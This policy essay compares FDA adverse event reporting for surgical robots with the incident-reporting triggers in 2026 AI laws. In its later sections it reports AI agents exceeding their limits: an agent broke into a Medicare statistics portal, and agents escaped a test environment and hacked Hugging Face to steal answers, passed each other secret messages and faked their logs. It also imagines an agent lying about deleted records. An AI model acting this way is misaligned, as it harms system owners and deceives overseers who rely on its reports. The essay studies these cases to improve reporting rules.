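# What adverse event reporting for surgical robots teaches about incident reporting for AI agents

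## How injuries and malfunctions of surgical robots are reported

Adverse event reporting means notifying a regulator when a product already on the market has harmed someone or has failed in a way that could cause harm. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs such a system for medical devices. It counts as an adverse event any death, injury or malfunction that someone reports in connection with a device, whether or not the device caused it. Reports on surgical robots go back to 2000, and researchers have studied thousands of them to learn which failures they capture and which they miss. These reports show how reporting rules work over many years, while the rules for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with limited human direction, are much newer.

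### The machine and the surgeon

The best-known surgical robot is the da Vinci, made by the Californian company Intuitive Surgical. The surgeon sits at a console away from the operating table and looks at a magnified 3D picture from a camera inside the patient's body. A cart beside the patient has three or four jointed arms that reach into the body through small cuts. The arms hold the camera and instruments such as scissors, graspers and cautery tools that burn tissue to cut it or stop bleeding. A separate cart holds the light source and other supporting equipment. Surgeons use such robots to remove gall bladders, wombs and prostates, and for many other procedures.

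Software connects the surgeon's hands to the instruments. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016), the source of much of the evidence about these machines, explains that the robot translates movements of the surgeon's hand, wrist and fingers into movements of miniature instruments. The system also filters out the surgeon's tremor, according to *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026), a review of lawsuits and complications. When the robot detects a fault it cannot clear itself, it stops the operation with a system error, and the team must either restart the machine or, if the error is not recoverable, continue without it.

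The surgeon controls the robot throughout an operation. The FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, a public guide to these devices, says they are not strictly robots, because none can operate on a patient without a person steering it. That may not be true of every future model. In September 2026 the FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), the news page of its device centre, listed a public workshop on robotic devices that can work autonomously or under remote control.

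According to Intuitive's *20 Million Patients Benefit from da Vinci Surgery Globally* (2026), surgeons worldwide had operated on more than 20 million people with da Vinci surgical robots by the end of 2025, and performed over 3.1 million procedures in that year. Intuitive (2026) counted 11,395 installed systems at the end of March 2026. The company therefore depends on thousands of hospitals to learn what happens when a robot fails.

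### From the operating room to the public database

One case that Alemzadeh and colleagues examined shows how much an incident report may have to cover. During a robotic operation in the chest, an electronic component failed and the machine went into a non-recoverable error. The surgeon chose to have the camera operated by hand instead of converting to conventional surgery. The operation took longer, the carbon dioxide used to create working space escaped, and the patient was harmed. Alemzadeh and colleagues name inadequate training and poor troubleshooting procedures as contributing causes, alongside the failed part.

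The FDA learns of such an event in stages. *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, divides reporting between the hospital and the manufacturer. They must produce a document called a medical device report.

The hospital's duty to report begins when its medical staff learn of the event, and depends on the outcome. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* says that if the device may have caused or contributed to a death, the hospital must tell both the FDA and the manufacturer. It must report a serious injury (one that threatens life, does permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage) only to the manufacturer, unless it does not know who made the device. The hospital need not report a malfunction that hurt nobody, but it may tell the FDA through MedWatch, the agency's voluntary reporting programme, which is also open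 to individual doctors and patients. So if the injury in the chest operation was serious but not fatal, the hospital would have reported it to the robot's manufacturer, which would then have told the FDA.

Hospitals have to report fairly little about an event. The current rule for them, the eCFR's *If I am a user facility, what information must I submit*, asks for the patient's age, gender and weight, the outcome, the date, the make and serial number of the device, and who was operating it. It also asks for a description of what happened and how the device was involved. The hospital has to provide only the details it can reasonably know. It must keep a file on the event for two years and send the FDA a yearly summary of its reports.

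The manufacturer has more to do than the hospital. *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me*, in the eCFR, requires it to report to the FDA any death or serious injury to which its device may have contributed, and any malfunction likely to lead to one if it happened again. The report is normally due within 30 days of the manufacturer learning of the event from any source, such as the hospital's form, a surgeon's phone call or a customer complaint. Alemzadeh and colleagues found 40 events that manufacturers had learned of through articles or legal disputes. The manufacturer must then try to get any information the hospital left out, investigate the event and evaluate its cause.

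The manufacturer includes the hospital's information in its own report, corrects it where necessary and adds the results of the investigation. The eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what information must I submit* requires the company to state whether the device came back for examination, and either to summarise the findings or to explain why it did not examine the device. The company must also disclose any remedial action. Facts that emerge later go into a supplementary report. The company that sells the robot therefore gives the first official account of why it failed.

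The FDA reviews the reports it receives and publishes them in MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), its public medical device database. Before publication, the agency removes trade secrets, personal details and the hospital's identity. According to the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, staff update the database monthly, and the search page covers the last ten years; older reports can be downloaded as files. A follow-up report keeps the original report's number and changes or adds to the existing entry.

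The FDA is replacing MAUDE, but the old database has stayed in use longer than planned. In March 2026 the agency launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single database for all the products it regulates, and planned to move device reports into it by the end of May. On August 18, The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) still drew on MAUDE. The change matters little for hospitals and manufacturers because their duty to report stays the same, as the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) points out.

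An entry in MAUDE has several dozen possible fields. Those that matter most for research are these:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Type of reportable event | Death, serious injury or malfunction, as the reporter classifies it |
| Dates | When the event happened, when the manufacturer learned of it, when the FDA received the report |
| Device | Brand, model and lot number, age, and who was operating it |
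| Problem codes | Standard codes for the device's failure and for the effect on the patient |
| Event description | Free text on what happened |
| Manufacturer narrative | Free text on what the manufacturer found or wants to add |
| Source | Whether a manufacturer, importer, hospital or volunteer reported, and the first reporter's occupation |
| Follow-up | Whether the manufacturer evaluated the device, and any remedial action, such as a recall |

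The two free-text fields together make up the narrative. Analysts can use codes to sort thousands of reports quickly, but only prose can describe the sequence of events in the chest operation, including the failed component and the improvised camera work.

According to the FDA, an entry in MAUDE counts as a death report only if the reporter believes that the device was, or may have been, a factor in the death, so the word "death" can appear in the narrative of an entry that is not a death report. MAUDE also does not display fields that the reporter left blank, which makes omissions easy to overlook.

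### Why the FDA collects reports, and why it warns against counting them

Testing before sale cannot find every problem. The FDA cleared surgical robots for hysterectomy, prostatectomy and partial removal of the colon on the basis of 30 days of patient follow-up. Follow-up that short misses any harm that takes a year to appear, and a trial of a few hundred operations will probably miss a fault that occurs once in ten thousand. Reports from ordinary use are meant to catch what testing misses. When the FDA launched AEMS, it said such reports were valuable because they could reveal patterns or clusters of events that might point to previously unknown risks. A single report rarely proves anything, but a dozen reports of the same broken part give engineers a reason to examine it.

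The FDA receives several hundred thousand device reports a year. Its guide for people who download the data, *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*, warns that these reports alone cannot establish how often an event occurs, whether it is becoming more common, or whether one device is worse than another. MAUDE is a form of passive surveillance, which relies on people to send reports, so it misses an unknown share of events. (Active surveillance collects outcomes from all uses of a product, or from a sample of them.) Some reports are inaccurate, others describe the same event twice, and often nobody has verified that the device was at fault. The database also lacks a denominator, the amount of device use needed to turn a count of events into a rate.

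Raw counts of reports can mislead a hospital that is choosing a surgical robot. In *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots*, Kirchner, Kim and colleagues (2022) collected 263 reports from August 2017 to November 2021, which described 265 events. Two models from one maker, the Mazor X and the Mazor X Stealth, accounted for 80 percent of them. Kirchner and colleagues attribute the high count to market share, as Mazor was the only supplier until 2016 and still dominated the market. They also suspect that surgical teams differ in what they report. One team may consider an unplanned reboot a reportable incident, while another restarts the machine and carries on.

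### The study of 10,624 reports

Alemzadeh and colleagues wanted to know whether robotic surgery had become safer as the technology developed. The team came from an engineering laboratory at the University of Illinois, the surgery department of Rush University Medical Center and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They took the missing denominator, the number of operations performed, from another source. Earlier studies of MAUDE had relied on people reading selected reports, 1,914 in the largest study. As far as the team knew, none had accounted for the number of operations.

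The researchers began with more than 2.9 million MAUDE records from January 2000 to December 2013, searched the device and manufacturer names for surgical robots, and removed duplicates. They then ran the narratives through their own language-processing program, which combined dictionaries of complications, instruments, types of surgery and malfunctions with grammatical rules. Some of these rules handled negation, so that a statement that no one was injured would not count as an injury. The program extracted details that the structured fields often lacked: the type of operation, the kind of malfunction, harm to the patient, and whether the team had to restart the robot, convert to another technique or reschedule. The researchers checked the results of each step by hand and read the injury and death reports from before 2013 themselves to classify the causes.

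This left 10,624 events. Reporters classified 8,061 of them (75.9 percent) as malfunctions, 1,391 (13.1 percent) as injuries and 144 (1.4 percent) as deaths. The remaining 1,028 were labeled "Other" or had no event type.

The team calculated the reporting rate using procedure counts from Intuitive's publications. Annual reports gave the number of US procedures for 2010 to 2013. For most of the earlier years, the researchers estimated the number by measuring the bars in graphs from investor presentations. When two figures disagreed, they used the higher one. The total was about 1.75 million procedures, which gives a rate of roughly six reports per thousand procedures.

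The rate of six in a thousand is a lower bound, and Alemzadeh and colleagues treat it as one. Unreported events make the numerator too small, and an overestimated procedure count makes the denominator too large, so both errors push the estimate down. The rate is therefore not the chance that something goes wrong in robotic surgery. The robot did not necessarily cause the 144 deaths either, since a report requires only that the device may have played a part.

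Another weakness is that the study's data end in 2013. Intuitive's worldwide procedure total for 2025 alone exceeds the US total for the study's 14 years. Still, no later study seems to have replaced it, and in July 2026 Keenan and colleagues called it the most comprehensive source of adverse event data on robotic surgery. It is better evidence of how a reporting system works than of how safe current da Vinci robots are.

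### The corresponding terms for AI agents

Suppose a small wholesaler uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices, compares them with orders and instructs the bank, without anyone approving each step. The company that built the agent is its developer, and the wholesaler, which uses it in its business, is the deployer. The agent then pays a forged invoice, and the wholesaler loses the money. This is an AI incident, an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Each law narrows that definition in its own way. If the bookkeeper had spotted the forgery and cancelled the payment in time, it would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not.

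In this example, the wholesaler corresponds roughly to the hospital and the developer to the manufacturer. The comparison is useful because robots and agents are both complex products that fail on other people's premises, where their makers can't see them. Yet the maker holds most of the evidence about the cause: the design records and returned instrument for a robot, or the model and often the activity log for an agent. The activity log stores the agent's inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and outputs.

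## Which events must be reported

Manufacturers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. The AI laws of 2026 require much less. Most of their tests for what must be reported are met only once someone has suffered harm, and the US state laws set the level of harm very high.

### The device test

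The rule is simpler for deaths and serious injuries. The manufacturer must report them if its information reasonably suggests that its device may have caused or contributed to them. It must report an injury even if the surgeon caused it by pressing the wrong pedal, because Part 803, the FDA's reporting regulation, counts user error among the ways a device can contribute to harm, along with faulty design, manufacture and labelling.

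The malfunction test concerns harm that has not happened yet, so it makes many near misses reportable. Suppose the tip of a grasper snaps off inside a patient's abdomen, but an assistant finds the fragment during the operation and the patient goes home unharmed. If a tip broke off again, the team might miss the fragment, which could damage an organ or require a second operation. The manufacturer has to report the first break if it considers such harm likely.

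Alemzadeh and colleagues counted 1,557 events in which burnt or broken pieces fell into the patient. Reporters classified 119 of these as injuries, one as a death, and nearly all the others as malfunctions. In 1,019 malfunctions, surgical teams noticed the fault before the operation began. They postponed 20 of those operations and switched to another technique in two. A rule that required reports only of actual harm would have left out almost all of these events.

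The test still requires a malfunction. If the robot works as designed but the surgeon nearly cuts an artery and a colleague intervenes in time, the event does not clearly meet the test.

A bigger weakness is the word "likely". Part 803 sets no numerical threshold for it, and the manufacturer decides what it means in each case. The company may leave a malfunction unreported if a person qualified to make a medical judgement would reasonably conclude that a repeat was unlikely to cause serious harm. The regulation names doctors, nurses, risk managers and biomedical engineers as qualified, and the company can use its own staff. It must keep the reasoning on file, where FDA inspectors can read it, but researchers see only the events that the company decided to report.

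### What the manufacturer's judgement did to the data

Intuitive's handling of broken instrument cables shows how much can depend on which events count as reportable. The cables run through an instrument's shaft and move its tip. In 2012 the company changed how it reported cable breaks, and Alemzadeh and colleagues found that reports of broken instruments rose suddenly after the middle of that year. In 2013 the FDA received 4,124 malfunction reports on surgical robots, more than half of the total for the study's 14 years. Adverse events per 100,000 procedures averaged about 550 between 2004 and 2011 and reached about 1,000 in 2013.

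In early 2013 the FDA raised concerns about the safety of robotic surgery, and the press began covering the subject. Alemzadeh and colleagues give both the new practice and this attention as possible reasons for the surge, but their data cannot separate the two.

The injury reports suggest that the attention mattered a lot. The FDA received 938 of them in 2013, two thirds of the 14-year total, and a new policy on cable breaks can hardly explain that. Yet when the researchers counted events by the year they happened, the rate of injuries and deaths stayed roughly level from 2007 on, at about 83 per 100,000 procedures. Many of the injury reports received in 2013 must therefore have described older operations.

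So a doubling of the event rate could mean that robots were failing twice as often, or that one company had started reporting damage it used to treat as ordinary wear. The steady rate of harm makes the second explanation more plausible. The reports aren't enough to determine which is right, because they don't record which criteria the company was using when it filed them.

Reporters also have to label each event, and the labels are unreliable. Alemzadeh and colleagues found 160 reports that reporters had labeled "Malfunction" or "Other" even though the text described an injury to the patient. That is only 1.5 percent of all reports, but it equals more than a tenth of the 1,391 events labeled "Injury". Some of the 160 labels may have been correct, because the legal test covers only serious injuries, while the researchers counted any injury. A small burn from a faulty instrument, for example,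 could properly be labeled a malfunction.

Of 536 reports about system errors, reporters filed 468 as "Other" and only 44 as malfunctions. They may have reasoned that a robot that detects a fault and stops is working as designed. But these errors were a leading reason surgeons stopped using the robot in the middle of an operation, and a search of the database for malfunctions alone would have missed most of them.

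### The tests in AI law

Three US states have passed laws that require reports on AI incidents: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). All three laws concern developers of "frontier models", defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that the laws define the reportable event, a "critical safety incident", identically.

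The text of the California law, which the policy archive AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, lists four such incidents:

- **Compromised weights.** Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that training has set and that determine its output), alters them or steals them, and a death or bodily injury results.
- **Catastrophic harm.** A single incident contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property. The model must have given expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or committed a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight.
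- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of the model, and this causes a death or bodily injury.
- **Deception.** The model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone has suffered harm, so it is the nearest thing in these laws to the malfunction test for devices. It is much harder to satisfy. A device manufacturer only has to judge what would happen if the malfunction happened again, while an AI developer has to find that several conditions hold at once, and experts disagree about two of them, deception and catastrophic risk. The clause on weights does not apply when a thief copies a frontier model's weights if the thief hurts nobody with them.

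The reports are short. California requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. New York's statute, published in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), requires the same four items. The laws differ mainly in who receives the report and when it is due. New York's reports go to the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In Illinois they go to the emergency management agency and the attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

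The start date of the Illinois reporting duty is somewhat uncertain. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the act's core requirements, including incident reports, begin on January 1, 2028.

The European Union has a lower threshold of harm but, for now, hardly anyone to whom it applies. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act obliges providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit scoring and border control (Annex III of the Act), and AI safety components in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

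- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

An event meets the definition if it causes even one death, or serious damage far below a billion dollars. The definition excludes malfunctions that could have caused such harm but did not.

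Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026, but the 2026 amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postpone the requirements for high-risk systems. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for Annex III and August 2, 2028 for Annex I. Few providers, if any, are likely to file under Article 73 before those dates.

Article 55 of the Act separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. A voluntary EU code of practice details how to do this. Pustozerova and colleagues call its Commitment 9 the most operationally detailed EU instrument on incident reporting. Commitment 9 covers the harms in Article 3 as well as serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model, including cyberattacks and the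 theft of its weights. This matters for AI agents because a breach can be serious before anyone has suffered injury or loss.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device rule | Device manufacturers (hospitals for deaths and serious injuries) | Death, serious injury, or malfunction likely to cause either | FDA | Normally 30 days for manufacturers | Throughout the robot studies |
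| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Same definition | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Same definition | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours; 24 hours in urgent cases | January 1, 2027 (core duties possibly 2028) |
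| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | National market surveillance authorities; AI Office for some providers | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | August 2026, but high-risk rules from December 2027 |
| EU code of practice, Commitment 9 | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Serious incident, including serious cybersecurity breaches | AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Duties since August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

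### The Medicare portal breach

An incident in Australia shows how these tests apply to a real AI agent. Early on June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. OpenAI was running it internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance.

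Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the event by August 12, after a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. On September 10 the company emailed the address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. According to the email, the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password. It had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records or personal information, or deleted anything.

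Services Australia noticed the email a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that it should have handled its response better.

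SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force at the time. Nobody stole the model's weights and nobody was hurt, so the clauses on compromised weights and loss of control do not apply. The clause on catastrophic harm comes closer because it mentions cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, which fairly describes what happened at the portal. But an attack counts only if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage.

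The remaining clause covers deception. The published accounts describe an agent that broke into someone else's server, but give no sign that it hid this from its developer. It would also be difficult to argue that unauthorised access to a statistics portal showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI probably could not rely on the exception for tests designed to provoke deception, because the agent's task concerned medical spending. Even so, on the known facts, it almost certainly had no duty to report the breach to California.

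The state's response to a more serious case supports this reading. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a sealed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to steal the test's answers. Arnold and Llerena checked the case against each element of the deception clause and found that the agents might have met each condition individually, but that it was far less clear that they had met all of them. Catastrophic risk was the hardest to establish. On August 10 an official of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

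Later in August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, another research group, published an investigation of the Hugging Face hack. They found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. This important evidence on whether the agents deceived their developer became public only after the state had given its view. The sequence supports Arnold and Llerena's objection in July that a developer often cannot tell whether an event involved deception or increased risk until someone has investigated it. The purpose of a report is to provide the information for that judgement.

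The New York and Illinois laws would not have changed the outcome in Australia, because neither was in force and both use California's definition. If the same breach happened in the spring of 2027, OpenAI would still not have to report it, although the deadline for reportable incidents would be shorter.

Article 73 does not cover the incident because a general research agent is not in itself a high-risk system, the rules for such systems do not yet apply, and the duty is to report to the authorities of the EU country where the incident occurred. It is also doubtful that there was serious harm as the Act defines it, since SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quoted the prime minister as saying that no personal information was believed to have been accessed.

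The EU code of practice is the most likely of these rules to cover the breach, because it names cyberattacks and OpenAI has signed it. But OpenAI could argue that the breach was not serious, or that the commitment does not extend to an unreleased agent and a server in Australia. A report under the code would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, and none of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government.

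A rule modelled on the malfunction test for devices would probably have required a report of the breach. The agent did not perform as intended, and if it used the same technique on a server with patient records, it could expose them. But legislators could not copy the device rule unchanged, because Part 803 covers devices that a manufacturer has put on the market, and OpenAI was still running this agent internally. The rule also defines serious injury as physical, so an AI version would have to include other harms, such as the exposure of medical records or a large financial loss.

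### A deletion that a backup undoes

In a hypothetical case with no break-in, the wholesaler that uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers asks the agent to remove duplicate entries from its accounts. The agent misreads the structure of the database and deletes three years of payment records. An employee notices within an hour and restores the records from the previous night's backup, but the company loses an afternoon's work.

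None of the AI rules in the table would require a report. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage is far below a billion dollars, so the state laws' clauses on harm do not apply. In the EU, an agent that does bookkeeping is unlikely to count as high-risk. Even at a power company, the same event would not be a serious incident, because the records were recovered and the definition requires the disruption of critical infrastructure to be irreversible. The code's provision on cybersecurity breaches does not apply either, because the agent had permission to use the system it was working in.

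The result would be the same if the agent had lied about it, for example by telling the employee that the records had never existed. The deception clause in the state laws covers deception of the developer that is aimed at the developer's own controls or monitoring. It does not cover an agent that deceives only the wholesaler, although the wholesaler is best placed to notice the damage.

It is less obvious how the malfunction test would apply. The agent clearly failed to perform as intended, but whether a repeat would be likely to cause serious harm depends partly on what we assume about backups. Serious harm may be unlikely if all the developer's customers keep reliable backups and check them. But if the wholesaler was just lucky that its backup had run the night before, a repeat would be likely to cause serious harm, at least under a rule that counts financial harm. The risk also depends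 on the setting, since an agent that deleted a hospital's medication records could injure patients within that same hour.

The developer might not be able to answer these questions because it does not know what safeguards its customers have, whereas a surgical robot's manufacturer can at least assume an operating room with trained staff. A test based on likely harm therefore gives the developer a lot of room to decide that someone else's safeguards will catch the next mistake.

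### Harm or malfunction as the trigger

The main advantage of a harm-based trigger is that it is fairly easy to apply, because a company usually knows whether somebody has died and doesn't need to estimate what might happen next time. The trigger also keeps the number of reports low, which matters for a state agency with a small staff. The Office of Emergency Services took this position after the Hugging Face hack, telling Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

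But severe outcomes can be poor guides to what is wrong with a product. Alemzadeh and colleagues read the 86 death reports filed up to 2012. Reporters attributed 53 of the deaths to the patient's health or the inherent risks of surgery and six to mistakes by the surgical team. The other 27 reports gave no usable cause. Most of the information about how the robots failed came from reports in which nobody was hurt:

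| Type of malfunction | Reports, 2000–2013 | Filed as injury or death | Share that a harm-only rule would have kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 120 | 8% |
| Sparking instruments or damaged tip covers | 1,111 | 193 | 17% |
| Unintended operation of instruments | 1,078 | 54 | 5% |
| System errors | 536 | 24 | 4% |
| Video and imaging problems | 275 | 18 | 7% |
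| Other, such as damaged cables and power supplies | 5,092 | 56 | 1% |

The shares in the last column are calculated from Alemzadeh and colleagues' counts. They are approximate because some events fall under more than one type and reporters did not always choose the right label. They still show roughly how many reports a harm-only rule would have excluded. Engineers studying instruments that moved without a command or failed to respond would have had 54 cases instead of more than a thousand.

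The last row supports the argument against a broad trigger. Almost half of all the reports concerned damaged cables, power supplies and similar faults, and about 90 of these reports involved no injury or death for every one that did. A broad trigger can produce so many trivial reports that a regulator may overlook the few that matter.

With AI agents the problem could be far worse. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. If one run in a million contained a reportable malfunction, a billion runs would produce a thousand reports from a single developer. Malfunctions may be much more common than that. According to Arnold and Llerena, AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on the hardest tasks in tests by METR. A rule requiring a separate report whenever an agent failed to perform as intended would be unworkable.

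Arnold and Llerena would widen the range of events that developers must report and make reporting less burdensome. Developers would have to report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that show a failure of safety or security. Only a small number of severe incidents would need a rapid response. For many others, developers could submit periodic reports with aggregated, anonymized details, or send a brief notice at first and a fuller account once they have dealt with the problem. The FDA already accepts summary reports on some device malfunctions.

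California has a channel that could serve this purpose. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law does not require a list of incidents, but legislators could add that requirement without creating a new procedure. The Medicare breach would then need its own report, and the deleted payment records would be one entry in a quarterly count if the wholesaler told the developer about them.

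Periodic summaries solve the problem of volume, but someone still has to decide which events are minor. If developers decide alone, a policy change at one company could move hundreds of events from one category to the other, as the change at Intuitive may have done with cable breaks. It would be safer for the regulator to name the events that always need an individual report, such as unauthorised access to an outside system or interference with monitoring, and to require developers to disclose any change in how they classify the rest. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, counts the sorting of incident information among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

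On balance, the evidence favours requiring developers to report malfunctions as well as harm, with individual reports for a short list of serious events and summaries for the rest. In the surgical robot reports, most of the engineering information comes from failures that harmed no one, and the Medicare breach shows how much a harm-based rule can miss. The burden on developers need not be high as long as the reports stay as brief as those the states now require.

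OpenAI, which had previously opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The law's yearly review will not be enough to change what triggers a report, because it directs the state's Department of Technology to reconsider the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not the definition of a critical safety incident. New York may have more room to change its trigger, because the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes a section on rulemaking authority.

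## Who files the reports

Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98 percent of the 10,624 surgical robot reports to the FDA that Alemzadeh and colleagues studied. People such as doctors, nurses and patients voluntarily filed the other 2 percent, roughly 200 reports over 14 years. The new AI laws similarly rely on developers to report incidents, and developers' disclosures in 2026 give a first idea of what to expect.

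### Why the company does the filing

The reporting rules explain most of the split. Most of the reports concerned malfunctions, which hospitals don't have to report, and hospitals must normally report to the FDA itself only after a death. Individual surgeons don't have to report to the FDA at all. In HealthLeaders' *Injuries Linked to Da Vinci Surgeries Underreported, Researchers Say* (2013), Marty Makary, a surgeon who led a Johns Hopkins University study of da Vinci reports, said doctors often leave the reporting to the manufacturer.

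Other devices show a similar pattern. *Safety reporting of Essure medical device* covers 4,994 reports on a contraceptive implant. The manufacturer submitted 4,509 of them, and only 38 went to the FDA first.

Inside hospitals, nurses seem to file most of the reports. For *Challenges and dynamics in reporting medical device incidents*, Mishali, Sheffer and Negev (2025) interviewed 31 people at Israeli healthcare institutions, device companies and the health ministry. A risk manager at one institution estimated that nurses filed about 97 percent of its reports, and a physician admitted never having looked into how to file one. But in *Reporting adverse events related to medical devices*, a survey of 297 nurses at one academic hospital, 195 didn't know that a national reporting system for equipment failures existed.

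Israel's medical device law is not yet in force, so its hospitals have weaker reporting duties than American ones. But official audits suggest that a legal duty alone does not change much.

### What audits of American hospitals found

A 1990 US law required hospitals to report device injuries and told GAO, Congress's audit office, to check whether they complied. In 1997, GAO found that manufacturers had sent the FDA almost four times as many reports in the four years after the law as in the four years before. GAO could not say how much of the increase came from hospitals, because until shortly before 1997 manufacturers did not have to disclose where they had heard of an injury.

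A later audit by the inspector general of the US health department found that hospitals and nursing homes were late with 39 percent of the death and injury reports they sent the FDA in 2007, according to HealthLeaders, and with at least 42 percent of the reports they sent manufacturers from 2003 to 2007. Manufacturers filed most of their reports on time. At least 526 facilities owed the FDA a yearly summary for 2006, but the agency could produce only 220, according to Health Imaging's *OIG asserts FDA's CDRH is not efficient*. The FDA may have lost some of the missing summaries.

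In December 2015 the FDA began inspecting 17 hospitals where it already knew of device problems, such as infections from contaminated endoscopes. Twelve had failed to report deaths or injuries properly, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Faults 12 Hospitals For Failing To Disclose Injuries, Deaths*. (JD Supra counts 15 cited hospitals, probably because the FDA also objected to missing written procedures.) Massachusetts General Hospital had delayed its reports on two deaths by 10 and 18 months. Huntington Memorial Hospital in California had not reported the death of a patient whose infection was probably related to 14 others from contaminated endoscopes, according to the hospital's own test results.

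The FDA did not choose these hospitals at random, so the failure rate may not hold for the whole country. But Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the agency's device centre, believed they were typical. According to The Cancer Letter's *FDA Finds Lapses in Reporting of Patient Harm, Deaths*, he inferred "limited to no reporting" at some hospitals because the FDA received so few reports relative to the number of hospitals in the country.

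### What the surgical team and the manufacturer each know

Explaining a failure usually requires information from both the surgical team and the manufacturer. The team knows the patient, the order in which things went wrong and how staff worked around the problem. The manufacturer has the robot's system logs, complaints from other hospitals and, if the hospital sends it back, the instrument itself.

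Reports on the da Vinci's robotic staplers, which cut tissue and close it with rows of staples, show how hard it is to combine the two. In *Robotic stapler use*, Giffen, Ezzone and Ekwenna (2021) reviewed 330 separate reports from 2014 to early 2020. In 32 of them, the manufacturer lacked the evidence to determine the cause. They set aside another 67 because they were incomplete or lacked detail. In two more, the company found no sign that the hospital had used a robotic stapler on the reported date, a mistake that only someone with the usage records could have caught.

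One patient in the remaining reports died. A staple line failed after the removal of part of the colon, and the patient needed further surgery. The reports record no error messages or complications during the first operation, but the surgeon, who had sewn over the staple line at the time, believed the stapler had failed. Both accounts may be accurate, since a stapler could complete its cycle without an error and still leave a line that leaks. Anyone with only the machine's records would probably have concluded the stapler had worked.

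Information also gets lost on its way to the manufacturer. Giffen and colleagues note that many reports did not come from the operating surgeon, which probably explains some of the missing details. In the Israeli interviews, a company's application specialist described getting inquiries from the third or fourth person in a chain, after the story had become more distorted at each step. A regulatory manager complained that hospitals sometimes threw the device away, so the manufacturer could not examine it.

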